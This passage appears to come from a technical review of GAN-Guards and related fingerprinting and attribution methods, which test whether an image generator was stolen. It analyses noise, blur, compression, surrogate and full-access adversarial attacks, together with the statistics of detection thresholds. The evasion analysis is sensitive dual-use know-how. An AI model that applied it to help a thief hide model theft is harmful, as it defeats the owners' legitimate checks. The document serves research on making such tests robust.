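| Gaussian blur | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
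| JPEG quality | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Mean SSIM with the unedited images | 92.20% | 82.97% | 82.10% |

The confidence score fell at each step, but GAN-Guards still detected both the physical copy and the extracted model at every strength. Hu and Pang show the scores only in a bar chart, so exact values have to be estimated. The total fall must be less than ten percentage points, though, because scores can't exceed 100% and those of the stolen models stayed above the 90% threshold.

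The confidence score gives poor warning that the test is about to fail, because it doesn't measure how close each image came to being labelled "honest". An edit could push every image most of the way to that label and hardly change the score, and a slightly stronger edit could then flip most of the labels. Hu and Pang did not increase the edits until the test failed, so nobody knows whether it would fail just beyond the strong setting or only under much stronger edits.

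According to Hu and Pang, each suspect model's score fell as the edits grew stronger. This appears to include the two honest models, whose images they also edited this time. If so, the edits lower this classifier's scores for images in general rather than specifically erasing the traces of theft. An owner who suspected heavy editing might then be able to lower the threshold without falsely accusing more companies, but two honest models are too few to rely on for this.

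The experiment is also less varied than it looks. If the filter and blur settings are widths in pixels, a width of 0.1 has no effect, because each adjacent pixel's weight is about e to the power of −50. At a width of 0.3, each adjacent pixel still contributes less than half a percent. The mild and medium settings would therefore be almost entirely noise and light compression, and only the strong setting would noticeably blur the images.

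SSIM falls by more than nine points from mild to medium but by less than one point from medium to strong, although the variance of the noise doubles in that second step. The blur may explain this, because blurring a noisy image averages some of the noise away. If Hu and Pang applied the edits in the order they list them, with noise first, the blur would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to roughly 0.057 at the strong setting but leave it at about 0.07 at the medium setting. The strong setting would then produce blurrier images with slightly less noise than the medium setting.

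The SSIM values also support reading the noise settings as variances. If 0.001 were a standard deviation, the noise would be only about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Light JPEG compression would then have to account for nearly all of the loss at the mild setting, where SSIM is down to 92%.

### Would customers accept the damaged images?

Hu and Pang argue that the strong setting makes the stolen model's images so poor that the model is almost unusable. GAN-Guards still passed at that setting, so they need this argument only for stronger edits, which they didn't try. The test might fail against those, but that matters little if the strong setting already ruins the product.

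The SSIM values only weakly support this. The medium setting scores almost the same as the strong one (82.97% against 82.10%), and Hu and Pang don't call its images unusable. Huang and colleagues consider the quality of compressed images acceptable at a much lower SSIM of 0.69, although their images are larger, which may make the damage easier to overlook.

SSIM is also an unreliable guide to what customers would accept. Cropped images scored only 0.25 to 0.27 in Huang and colleagues' tests, yet a slightly cropped portrait still looks good. The score is low because cropping shifts everything in the picture, so SSIM may compare an eye with part of a cheek, for example.

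The claim that the images are almost unusable is therefore based on how Hu and Pang's printed examples look. They did not ask viewers to rate the edited images, and they report no FID for them. FID would be the more relevant measure because it doesn't need the unedited versions.

Their judgement may still be right. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is obvious in a small picture, and even if the blur reduces it, the result is both grainy and soft. But the same reasoning applies to the rival tests, because the hidden string and the discriminator test failed under noise of the same strength, applied without blur. If the strong setting degrades the images too much for a thief to use, that noise probably does too, and the rival tests' failures under noise matter less in practice. If the images are still good enough, a thief may also be able to use somewhat stronger edits, and GAN-Guards has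 not been tested against those.

A thief might also be able to repair the images before releasing them. Noise of this strength, about 25 steps on the 256-step scale, is a standard test for denoising programs, and good ones remove most of it from ordinary photographs. They would have less information to work with in a 64-by-64-pixel image. Hu and Pang did not test any such repair, which could raise or lower the confidence score. A denoiser might recover the unedited image closely enough to restore the score, or it might replace fine detail with estimates and remove some of the traces that the noise had only obscured.

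Yu and colleagues considered a related attack in which someone trains a network to remove the hidden string from images. They thought it impractical because the attacker would need pairs of images with and without the mark, and the owner keeps the marking program private. This is a good argument against a network trained to remove this particular mark, but a general denoiser might still work, because it can learn from ordinary photographs and may treat a faint mark as noise.

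Upscaling is another way to make poor images saleable. A company is unlikely to sell 64 by 64 pixel images anyway, and an upscaling program would add detail learned from its own training data, not from the stolen model. The owner could shrink the images again before testing them. This would discard most of the added detail and average out much of any noise added after upscaling, but it would not restore traces that the thief destroyed before upscaling. None of these experiments covers this case.

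A thief may also have better options than degrading the model's outputs. For example, fine-tuning the stolen model defeated all three ownership tests that Hu and Pang tried it against.

### What small images leave open

A face shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels shows no pores or separate hairs, so GAN-Guards must rely on features that are fairly coarse by the standards of a normal photograph. That may be why noise and compression had so little effect. With larger images, the classifier could learn from much finer detail, which might make it more accurate on unedited images but easier to fool with edits.

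The thief also has more freedom with larger images. A blur one pixel wide is clearly visible in a 64-pixel face, while a picture 1,024 pixels across needs a blur about 16 pixels wide to look equally soft. The thief could therefore blur the larger picture by one or two pixels and remove its finest patterns without anyone noticing. But a large image also contains far more evidence, and the owner can shrink it to focus on coarse features that such a blur doesn't affect. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

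Hu and Pang's choice of edits was also narrow. They didn't try cropping, resizing or colour changes, all of which reduce quality very little, and they used one fixed setting for each edit in the main experiment. Cropping would be a particularly useful test because it moves the face within the frame but leaves fine texture intact. A classifier that relied on the position of features would therefore lose more accuracy from cropping than from noise. Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both included cropping, and the hidden string in the bedroom pictures withstood much less of it than the one in the faces.

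## What happens when the thief knows how the test works?

Most methods that read natural fingerprints fail against an attacker who knows how they work, and several fail against ordinary edits such as resizing. The main evidence is Yao and Juarez's *Smudged Fingerprints*, which studies attribution methods and does not include GAN-Guards. Its results may not fully apply to ownership tests, because GAN-Guards withstood stronger noise and compression than the study used in its standard edits.

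### Fourteen methods and twelve generators

Yao and Juarez collected images from 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. All 12 were trained on FFHQ, the portrait collection that Hu and Pang also used, and produced faces of 256 by 256 pixels. An attribution method had to identify which generator made each face. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

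The researchers rebuilt 14 fingerprinting methods from earlier work. Four use pixel values, seven use frequencies (how much of the image consists of coarse or fine patterns), and three use features learned by a neural network. Where a method needed a separate classifier to match its fingerprint to a generator, they trained one on 1,000 images per generator.

Write F(x) for the generator that a method names when given image x, and y for the true one. Removal means finding an altered image x′ such that

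$$F(x') \neq y \quad\text{while}\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Forgery has the same limit but requires F(x′) = t, where t is a wrong generator the attacker picks in advance. The limit ε was 0.025, so no colour value could change by more than 2.5% of the brightness range, or about six steps on the 256-step scale. Generic edits such as blur had no per-pixel limit, but had to meet the same LPIPS and PSNR limits as the calculated changes.

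The attack success rate covers only images that the method attributed correctly before the attack, up to 100 per generator. It therefore measures how often an attack overturns a correct attribution, but not how accurate the method was before the attack.

Two of the five attack strategies need no access to the test. One applies generic edits, and the other plans its changes on a surrogate. The other three assume full access and differ in how the attacker works out each pixel's effect on the verdict. Some fingerprints allow an exact calculation, some need an approximate formula, and others require the attacker to train a network that imitates the fingerprint calculation.

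The table shows how often removal succeeded, in percent. The generic-edits column gives the result for the most successful of the four edits, and the full-access column gives the result for the most successful of the three strategies.

| What the method examines | Accuracy before attack | Generic edit | Surrogate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saturated pixels | 23.8 | 13.3 (blur) | 13.5 | 59.4 |
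| Which pixel values occur side by side | 91.0 | 51.4 (resizing) | 84.8 | 97.5 |
| The same, across colour channels | 87.3 | 42.4 (resizing) | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Distance from real images, in pixel values | 63.8 | 1.2 (blur) | 2.3 | 91.4 |
| Residue left after denoising | 66.7 | 13.5 (blur) | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| Strength of each frequency | 80.9 | 94.1 (resizing) | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| How strength fades towards high frequencies | 79.0 | 98.6 (resizing) | 99.8 | 99.1 |
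| Statistics of JPEG-style patterns | 94.9 | 81.2 (resizing) | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Repetition within the noise residue | 39.7 | 25.2 (resizing) | 35.2 | 100.0 |
| Frequencies by direction | 27.1 | 32.2 (resizing) | 15.1 | 77.4 |
| Distance from real images, in frequencies | 84.2 | 68.6 (resizing) | 70.6 | 31.1 |
| Network trained on frequencies | 90.1 | 75.9 (resizing) | 82.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50 network | 98.5 | 49.0 (resizing) | 78.2 | 100.0 |
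| Distance from real images, in learned features | 87.9 | 34.6 (resizing) | 55.9 | 84.5 |

### Generic edits alone

The generic edits were mild: noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, a half-pixel blur, JPEG compression at quality 95, or shrinking the image to 90% of its size and enlarging it again. The attacker applied one of them once, without knowing anything about the method. For six of the 14 methods, at least one edit succeeded on more than half the images.

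Resizing was the most damaging attack against 11 of the 14 methods, and blur was the most damaging against the other three. Noise succeeded on more than half the images for only one method, and compression did so for none. The highest success rate was 98.63%, for resizing against a method whose fingerprint consists of only three numbers, which describe how an image's frequencies fade towards the finest detail. Shrinking and enlarging an image discards some of that detail, so it changes almost exactly what the three numbers measure.

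The University of Edinburgh announced the results in March 2026, when the pair were presenting them in Munich. In the announcement, Yao said they had expected sophisticated attacks to work but were surprised that everyday edits worked too. Yao added that fingerprint-based methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits an image. This matters for ownership tests even if nobody is cheating, because an owner who collects a rival's images from social networks will often get copies the platform has already resized and compressed.

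### Imitating the classifier

For the surrogate attack, Yao and Juarez trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the 12 generators' images apart, then calculated small changes to the images that fooled it. Classifiers trained for the same task often rely on similar features, so a change that fools one has a fair chance of fooling another.

Removal by this route worked on more than half the images for nine methods, and on more than 80% for six of them. Generic edits sometimes did more damage. Blur did slightly more to the method that uses denoising residue, and resizing did about twice as much to the one that sorts frequencies by direction.

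The study's way of counting successes probably overstates how well this attack works. Yao and Juarez tried six settings on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. An attacker without access to the real method could not check which of the six altered images had evaded it, and would have to guess which one to release.

A good enough surrogate is almost as useful as the real test. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves a bound on the difference. Suppose the real test gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the label the attacker wants, and the surrogate's score never differs from it by more than e on any image the attacker could produce. Then the images that the attacker plans on the surrogate get an average score from the real test of at least

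$$W - 2e - \alpha$$

W is the highest average the attacker could reach with full access, and α is what the attacker loses by searching imperfectly. The error e counts twice because the surrogate may score the best alteration too low and the one the attacker chooses too high. If e is 0.05 and the search is nearly perfect, the attacker is at most about 0.1 below W.

An attacker who can see a test's scores can train a surrogate that imitates the test, and attacks planned on the surrogate can work almost as well as attacks on the test itself. Yao built a test on CLIP, an image-recognition network whose weights are public, to separate real photographs from images made by two versions of Stable Diffusion. After about 2,000 queries, attacks planned on the surrogate scored within 0.003 of attacks on the test. GAN-Guards prevents this because outsiders can't query its classifier. However, the surrogate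 in *Smudged Fingerprints* needed no queries because it learned only from the generators' images.

### Full access

When the attacker had full access to the method, removal succeeded on more than 80% of images for 11 of the 14 methods, and on every image for four of them. One of those four was the ResNet-50 network, the most accurate method in the study, which had correctly attributed 98.47% of unaltered images.

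Such an accurate classifier can fail completely because an image of this size contains nearly 200,000 colour values, and an attacker with full access can calculate whether to raise or lower each one to weaken the correct answer. No single change is visible, but their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

The three methods that did better are less secure than they look. Two of them were right about barely a quarter of unaltered images. The third measures how far an image's frequencies are from those of real images. Removal with full access succeeded on only 31% of its images, but the surrogate attack succeeded on 71%, and an attacker with full access could use that attack too. The 31% was low because the attack imitated the method's fingerprint calculation poorly. Yao and Juarez say they did not optimise their attacks or tailor them to particular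 methods, so all these success rates could probably go higher.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh describe the strongest attackers as having full knowledge of an image generator. In the experiments, these attackers had full access to the attribution method, but no attacker had access to a generator's internals.

### Why forgery is harder than removal

An attacker might forge a fingerprint to blame a company for harmful images that its system never made. Forging a fingerprint is harder than removing one. Removal succeeds if the image gets any of the 11 wrong labels, so the attacker only has to push it across the nearest boundary. To forge a fingerprint, the attacker has to move the image into the region of one particular generator, which may be small and far away.

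Surrogate attacks forged the chosen fingerprint on at most 25.5% of images, and on fewer than 15% for 12 of the 14 methods. Some of these successes were due to chance. If every successful removal led to the image being attributed to one of the 11 wrong generators at random, the chosen one would come up about 9% of the time. For the ResNet-50 network, removal succeeded on 78.2% of images, so chance alone would produce a forgery rate of about 7%. The actual rate was 5.7%, so the attack apparently had no control over which wrong generator an image was attributed to.

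Full access gives the attacker that control. For four methods, removal succeeded every time and forgery succeeded on more than 97% of images.

The gap between removal and forgery also narrows as the number of labels falls, and it disappears with two labels. In Yao's experiments with three categories, attackers who could see the test's scores moved 89% to 100% of images to the label they wanted, depending on the direction. No colour value changed by more than two steps on the 256-step scale, about a third of what *Smudged Fingerprints* allowed. GAN-Guards has two labels, so the removal results are the relevant ones.

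Yao and Juarez also compared the generators and found that the easier a generator's fingerprint was to remove, the harder it tended to be to imitate. They suggest that easily removed fingerprints occupy isolated regions, which are easy to leave but hard to enter. GAN fingerprints were generally easier to remove and harder to imitate than those of diffusion models and VAEs. Hu and Pang's experiments targeted only GANs. Still, the attribution method mattered more than the generator, and different generators were vulnerable under different methods.

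### Were the accurate methods more fragile?

Yao and Juarez conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because attacks tended to succeed more often against the more accurate methods. In their surrogate attacks, removal succeeded on an average of 83% of images for the nine methods with an accuracy above 70%, and on 15% for the other five.

Within the group of nine, though, the more accurate methods were not more fragile. The most accurate, the ResNet-50 network, resisted the surrogate better than six of the others. With full access, the two groups have similar averages, 88% and 86%. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) retested seven of the methods with larger permitted changes and concluded that accuracy is not correlated with robustness. The evidence for a general trade-off seems weak.

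Part of the pattern comes from how the study measures an attack's success. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right about one generator in 12, and no edit could change its answer. Every attack on it would have a success rate of zero, even though the classifier would be useless. This effect may explain some of the apparent robustness of the three methods with accuracies between 24% and 40%.

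The rest may depend on what the surrogate learns. An ordinary classifier trained on images will pick up whichever traces are easiest to learn. An accurate method probably relies on many of the same traces, so it is vulnerable to the same changes. A method that relies on more obscure traces is less likely to be disrupted by accident, but those traces may also identify generators less reliably. This is speculative, as the study doesn't examine which traces the surrogate used.

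Raising a test's accuracy doesn't in itself make it safer. Yao retrained the CLIP-based test and improved its accuracy from 52% to 87%. With changes of up to two steps, the success rate of the least successful attack direction rose from 89% to 97%. With changes of up to eight steps, every direction still had a 100% success rate.

Two methods with moderate accuracy held up well as long as the attacker had no access to them. One subtracts a denoised copy from the image and looks for the generator's trace in the residue. It identified the generator correctly in 67% of unaltered images, and surrogate removal succeeded on under 10% of those. Yao and Juarez think structured residue of this kind is hard to remove without knowing how the method extracts it.

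The other method assumes that real photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and measures how a generated image deviates from that surface. The surrogate attack succeeded on only 2.3% of the images the method had identified correctly. Yao and Juarez attribute this to images from one generator forming a tight cluster in this space. The method measures deviation in pixel values, and the attack is allowed to change each pixel value only slightly, so an altered image rarely leaves its cluster. When the same method measures deviation in frequencies or learned features, small pixel changes can add up to a large movement, and surrogate removal succeeded on 71% of images with frequencies and 56% with learned features.

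The residue and manifold methods would each still have attributed roughly 60% of all images correctly after the surrogate attack, compared with about 21% for the ResNet-50 network. With full access, removal succeeded on 100% of images for the residue method and 91% for the manifold method, so their advantage lasts only while the attacker can't see how they work.

### A fooled method does not mean a clean image

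Yao and Juarez caution that a successful removal attack does not prove the fingerprint is gone. The attack suppresses enough of the fingerprint to change the test's result in one particular set-up, but another test might still detect what remains.

Their own results support this. The surrogate doesn't depend on the method that will examine the image, so all 14 methods were tested on images altered in the same way. The alterations turned 78% of the ResNet-50 network's correct answers into wrong ones, but only 2.3% of the pixel-based manifold method's. Many of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong after alteration must still have contained a trace that identified their source.

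Yao and Juarez also suspect that removing a fingerprint leaves marks that a detector could learn to recognise, though they did not test this. In an ownership case, such marks would be more telling than signs of compression, because few honest companies would have a reason to make changes designed to fool an attribution method.

There is a limit beyond which no test could work. Yao proves it for any test that has only the image to go on. In an ownership dispute, let P be the distribution of an honest model's images and let Q be any distribution that the thief can produce by altering stolen images within some limit. A test f gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for being honest. Then

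$$\sup_f \left( \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \sup_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \right) = \inf_Q \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The left side is the largest lead that any test can guarantee for honest images over altered stolen ones. The right side is the total variation distance between the honest images and the closest imitation the thief can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0, better training can't help, because the thief's images are statistically the same as an honest model's. If it is larger, some test could succeed in principle, even if the one in use fails.

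Yao confirmed the formula on toy images of six bits each, which are small enough for a computer to calculate both sides of the formula, but did not estimate the distance for realistic images. Without that estimate, nobody can say how many of the failures in *Smudged Fingerprints* were inevitable, though the manifold method's result suggests that many of those caused by the surrogate were avoidable.

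### Why did GAN-Guards survive similar edits?

GAN-Guards kept all its verdicts correct under the same half-pixel blur, stronger compression (quality 85 rather than 95) and noise whose standard deviation was probably about 20 times as large. One obvious difference is that GAN-Guards bases its verdict on 1,000 images and an attribution method judges each image separately. But this doesn't make GAN-Guards harder to defeat. If the classifier labels a share C of a stolen model's images as stolen, and an edit changes a fraction a of those labels to "honest", the confidence score becomes

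$$C' = C\,(1-a)$$

This ignores any labels that change the other way. Even if C starts at 100%, an edit that succeeds on just over 10% of images takes the score below the 90% threshold. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, at least one generic edit succeeded more than 10% of the time against 13 of the 14 methods. Under the batch verdict, those partial failures would have become missed thefts. GAN-Guards must have survived because the edits changed very few of its labels.

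The number of labels may partly explain that. When an edit blurs the differences between 12 generators, an image can be attributed to any of 11 wrong ones, some of which may be similar to the right one. GAN-Guards only has to separate stolen from honest. Its classifier also had to label the substitute model's images as stolen, although they differ somewhat from the target's, and this may have given it some tolerance for edits.

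GAN-Guards also had more training data, with 400,000 images compared with 12,000 for each method in the attribution study. More data probably makes a classifier rely less on accidental patterns that a slight blur can destroy. GAN-Guards' small images may also have helped.

Hu and Pang also did not test resizing, the most damaging edit for most attribution methods. GAN-Guards may handle it no better than those methods do.

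Finally, Hu and Pang may have been lucky with their classifiers. The method in *Smudged Fingerprints* most similar to GAN-Guards is ResNet-50, which uses the same network design. Mild JPEG compression defeated it on 34% of images on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 57 percentage points. The paper describes five runs, but a spread that large around 34% is possible only with three, one close to 100% and two close to 0%. The figures therefore seem to come from three runs, and mild compression apparently ruined the classifier in one and did almost nothing in the other two.

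If one in three GAN-Guards classifiers had a hidden weakness like this, there would still be about a 20% chance, or (2/3)⁴, that none of the classifiers for Hu and Pang's four target models had it. An owner can deal with the problem fairly easily by testing the classifier on edited images before relying on it, and training another if it fails.

### What a better-informed thief might do to GAN-Guards

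Hu and Pang tested two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, the thief combines the four edits at a chosen strength. In the other, the thief releases images from an earlier, less finished version of the extracted model. Neither thief trains a surrogate or calculates which pixels to change. By the standards of *Smudged Fingerprints*, both thieves have the lowest level of knowledge, except that they know roughly how the test works. No published study appears to have tested GAN-Guards against anything stronger, so what follows is inference from other classifiers.

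A surrogate attack would probably defeat GAN-Guards as published. It needs to succeed on only a little over 10% of images, and it reached that rate against 12 of the 14 attribution methods. If it worked as well as it did on the ResNet-50 method, the confidence score would fall from 100% to about 22%. If it worked half as well, the score would be 61%, still far below the threshold.

A thief's attack may well be weaker than the attribution study suggests. The thief would not have the full list of models that the study's surrogate learned from, and counting six attempts as one inflated that surrogate's success rates. An image of 64 by 64 pixels also has only a sixteenth as many values to change as one of 256 by 256, so the total effect on the verdict should be smaller if the limit on changing each value is the same.

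Changes planned on one kind of network also don't always work on another. Yao used a surrogate built on CLIP's features to attack a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with changes of up to eight steps. The attack made the network classify 45 of 117 generated images (38%) as real, but none of 122 real images as generated. These results don't show which rate a thief should expect when trying to make a stolen model's outputs pass as an honest model's. A rate of 38% would be more than enough against GAN-Guards, while a rate of zero would leave the test intact.

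A thief who obtained the classifier would almost certainly defeat the test. The classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no special protection against changes calculated to fool it, and attackers with full access to the ResNet-50 attribution method defeated it on every image. The test's security therefore depends on keeping the classifier confidential, as Hu and Pang require.

Confidentiality gives less protection against a surrogate. The thief already has all the target model's images needed to train one, but would also have to find images that resemble those of the owner's honest model. Whether the attack works probably depends mainly on how close the resemblance has to be, which researchers could test with few resources.

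## Can more samples rescue a weakened test?

More samples help the owner only while a stolen model's altered images still score above the decision threshold. Once the alteration pushes their scores below the threshold, a larger batch makes the wrong verdict more certain. Lowering the threshold helps more than adding samples. In theory, a perfect test with enough images could overcome almost any alteration, but this relies on assumptions that mostly fail in a real dispute.

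### The confidence score as a series of coin tosses

Suppose the GAN-Guards classifier labels each of a model's images "stolen" with the same probability p, independently of the others. Call p the model's true rate. The number of "stolen" labels in a batch then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. Hu and Pang's algorithm declares theft only if the score is above 90%, so a batch of 1,000 images needs at least 901 such labels. The chance of getting them is

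$$\sum_{k=901}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{1000-k}$$

The table shows how often the test would declare theft.

| True rate | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 92% | 72% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| 88% | 23% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If an edit lowers a stolen model's true rate from 95% to 92%, an owner who tests 100 images will miss the theft more than a quarter of the time, but an owner who tests 1,000 will rarely miss it. If the edit lowers the rate to 88%, the chance of detecting the theft is 23% with 100 images, 2% with 1,000, and less than one in a billion with 10,000.

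The score typically misses the true rate by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of images. Near the threshold this is 3 percentage points for 100 images, 1 point for 1,000 and 0.3 points for 10,000, so halving the error takes four times as many images. A stolen model with a true rate of 92% needs about 1,000 images for a 99% chance of detection. At 91% it needs about 4,500, and at 90% or below no number is enough.

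The same arithmetic applies to models that were not stolen. If the classifier labeled 92% of an honest company's images "stolen", a batch of 1,000 would lead to a false accusation 99% of the time, and a second batch would almost certainly produce the same error.

### Hu and Pang's choice of 1,000 images

Hu and Pang tried batches of 100 to 9,000 images and found that the scores of all four unaltered suspects stabilized from about 1,000 images. This is roughly what the binomial model predicts. The score of a suspect with a true rate of 50% would typically be off by 5 percentage points with 100 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 9,000.

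The paper concludes that the test needs about 1,000 images, but clear cases need far fewer. If a stolen model's true rate is 99%, a 20-image test detects it 98% of the time. The same test would wrongly identify a model that was not stolen, with a true rate of 50%, about once in 50,000 tries. The other 980 images matter only for models close to the threshold, and an unaltered stolen model is not close to it.

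The experiment included no altered images, so it doesn't show whether a larger batch helps against obfuscation. A larger batch clearly would not help against some obfuscation. When Hu and Pang fine-tuned their stolen face generators on new photographs, the copied model scored 40.10% and the extracted model 28.00%, so neither has a realistic chance of producing 901 "stolen" labels in 1,000.

### What a lower threshold buys

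Hu and Pang's plot of suspect scores shows the range of thresholds that would cause no errors. They chose one near the top of that range, which favours the thief. For a stolen model that starts at 100%, lowering the threshold from 90% to 60% would mean an edit has to change just over 40% of the labels to evade the test, instead of just over 10%.

A lower threshold and more images could help against a surrogate attack. An attack half as effective as the one on the ResNet-50 attribution method would leave a score of about 61%, and the thief would escape at the published threshold. At a threshold of 60%, the owner would detect the theft about 73% of the time with 1,000 images and 98% of the time with 10,000. An attack as effective as the original would leave a score of about 22%, and the thief would escape at either threshold.

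Suppose an edited stolen model has a true rate of 88% and an honest model has a true rate of 50%. Even with 1,000 images, the published test misses the theft 98% of the time because its threshold is too high. With a threshold of 72% and only 100 images, the chance of missing the theft and the chance of accusing the honest model would both be below one in 10,000.

The owner can't keep lowering the threshold, because the classifier also labels some images from honest models "stolen". The honest models in Hu and Pang's plot appear to score above 20%. To catch the fine-tuned extracted model, the owner would need a threshold below 28%, which is probably too close to the honest scores to be safe. The owner also needs to know how high honest models can score, which requires testing more of them.

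### How much evidence one image can hold

Moving the threshold makes better use of the labels, but the classifier may have ignored evidence in the images themselves. How well any test could do depends on the total variation distance (TV), which Yao's limit also uses. Between the distribution P of an honest model's images and the distribution Q of the images that the thief releases, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert=\frac12\sum_x\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$$

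Here A can be any set of images, such as all those that the classifier labels "stolen". TV is therefore the largest gap that any yes-or-no question about a single image could produce. In the example with true rates of 88% and 50%, the classifier produces a gap of 0.38, so TV is at least that large. A better question might produce a larger gap.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains what TV means for errors. If an image is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible test is wrong with probability

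$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

At a TV of 0.1, this error rate is 45%, only slightly better than the 50% from a coin toss. Perfect accuracy requires a TV of 1, meaning the two distributions don't overlap.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on detectors of AI-written text. Their proof works for any two distributions, so it also covers images. They use the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the discriminator test. It comes from a curve that plots the share of stolen images a test catches against the share of honest images it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. By the definition of TV, the first share can exceed the second by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. The area under the curve is therefore at most

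$$\int_0^1\min(x+\mathrm{TV},\,1)\,dx=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, a test's AUROC is at most 0.595, where 0.5 is random guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A test that detects 90% of images from a stolen model and wrongly flags only 1% of images from other models requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The formula gives a ceiling, and most pairs of distributions don't reach it. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that some pairs do, but they construct those pairs specially. In general, the best test's AUROC lies somewhere between

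$$\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

so a TV of 0.1 means an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.595. Either way, a test that sees one image would be nearly useless.

### How the evidence adds up

An owner with 1,000 images is in a much better position. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to the first version of this limit by showing that enough independent samples will tell the two distributions apart, as long as they are not identical. They noted that investigators often have many samples from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account.

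The argument takes three steps. It uses the overlap between the distributions, which statisticians call the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$B=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

1. A small TV allows a large overlap, but any TV above zero keeps B below 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$B\le\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$$

2. For n independent images, the probabilities multiply, so the overlap between whole batches is B to the power of n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows.

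3. TV is always at least 1 minus the overlap. Writing TV with a subscript n for the distance between batches of n images,

$$\mathrm{TV}_n\ge1-B^n\ge1-(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}$$

With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 images, the right-hand side is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.993$$

The best test would then be wrong less than 0.4% of the time, although on one image it is wrong 45% of the time. With a TV of 0.01, the same 1,000 images guarantee only

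$$1-0.9999^{500}\approx0.049$$

which allows an error rate of almost 48%. To guarantee a batch distance of 0.99, the owner needs about 920 images in the first case and 92,000 in the second. A thief who makes the distance ten times smaller can therefore force the owner to collect a hundred times as many images.

That is the worst case, and the real requirement may be much lower. Kontorovich (2024) proves in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that the single-sample distances alone don't determine the batch distance. In the worst case, upper and lower estimates based on them must differ by a factor of about the square root of n. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that both extremes can occur even when every sample comes from the same distribution.

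Two cases with a TV of 0.01 show how wide the range is. Suppose 1% of the images from the thief's model contain a glitch that no honest model produces. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain at least one glitch, which is enough to tell the thief's model from an honest one. Now suppose the only difference is a feature that appears in 50.5% of one source's images and 49.5% of the other's. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) uses two coins of this kind to show that the distance may grow only with the square root of the number of samples. For 1,000 images, the batch distance is about 0.25, and the best test is wrong about 38% of the time. Noise, blur and compression affect every image a little, so the difference they leave between the sources is probably closer to the second case.

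Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this in practice. A simple word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 73% on single passages of human and machine text and 97% on pairs from the same source. The second passage alone can't explain this gain, because if 73% had been the best possible result on one passage, no test on two independent passages could have exceeded about 96%. The classifier must have used the evidence less fully in single passages than in pairs. Rewording the machine text with software made detection worse by roughly 15%, but longer samples still helped.

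Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when someone pushes the distributions closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence investigators can collect from the difference that remains. If the thief's images became statistically identical to an honest model's, no number of samples would help.

### When an edit creates evidence

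The data-processing inequality is a basic rule about what editing does to evidence. Let K be any way of processing an image, including adding random noise. If someone applies K to the images from both sources, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(K(P),K(Q))\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

A test on the original images can always do at least as well as a test on the processed ones, because anyone holding the originals could apply K and then run whatever test works best on processed images.

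The rule also applies to the owner's own methods. Reducing each image to a label of "stolen" or "honest" is a form of processing, so it can lose evidence but can't create any. The best possible test keeps a weight for each image and adds the weights up:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}$$

A positive total suggests theft. GAN-Guards only counts labels, so an owner could probably get more evidence from 1,000 images by using the classifier's confidence about each one.

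Blurring the stolen images doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence against the thief, because the rule covers only the case where the same edit is applied to both sources. If the thief blurs and honest companies don't, the relevant distance is between P and K(Q), which can be larger than the original distance. In an extreme case, if the thief puts a red border on every image and nobody else does, the TV becomes 1, and one image is enough to tell the sources apart.

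The border doesn't show that the model came from the target, though, so GAN-Guards has no reason to count it as a sign of theft. Ordinary edits such as compression are a much weaker clue, because honest companies make them too.

The clue also doesn't get stronger as the batch grows. Suppose every thief applies a certain blur, and so does one honest company in five. Finding the blur in one image multiplies the odds of theft by five. Finding it in another 999 images from the same company adds little or nothing, because a company that blurs one image probably blurs them all. If the owner compares the suspect only with honest companies that use the same blur, the data-processing inequality applies again, so the blur cannot add evidence and may remove some.

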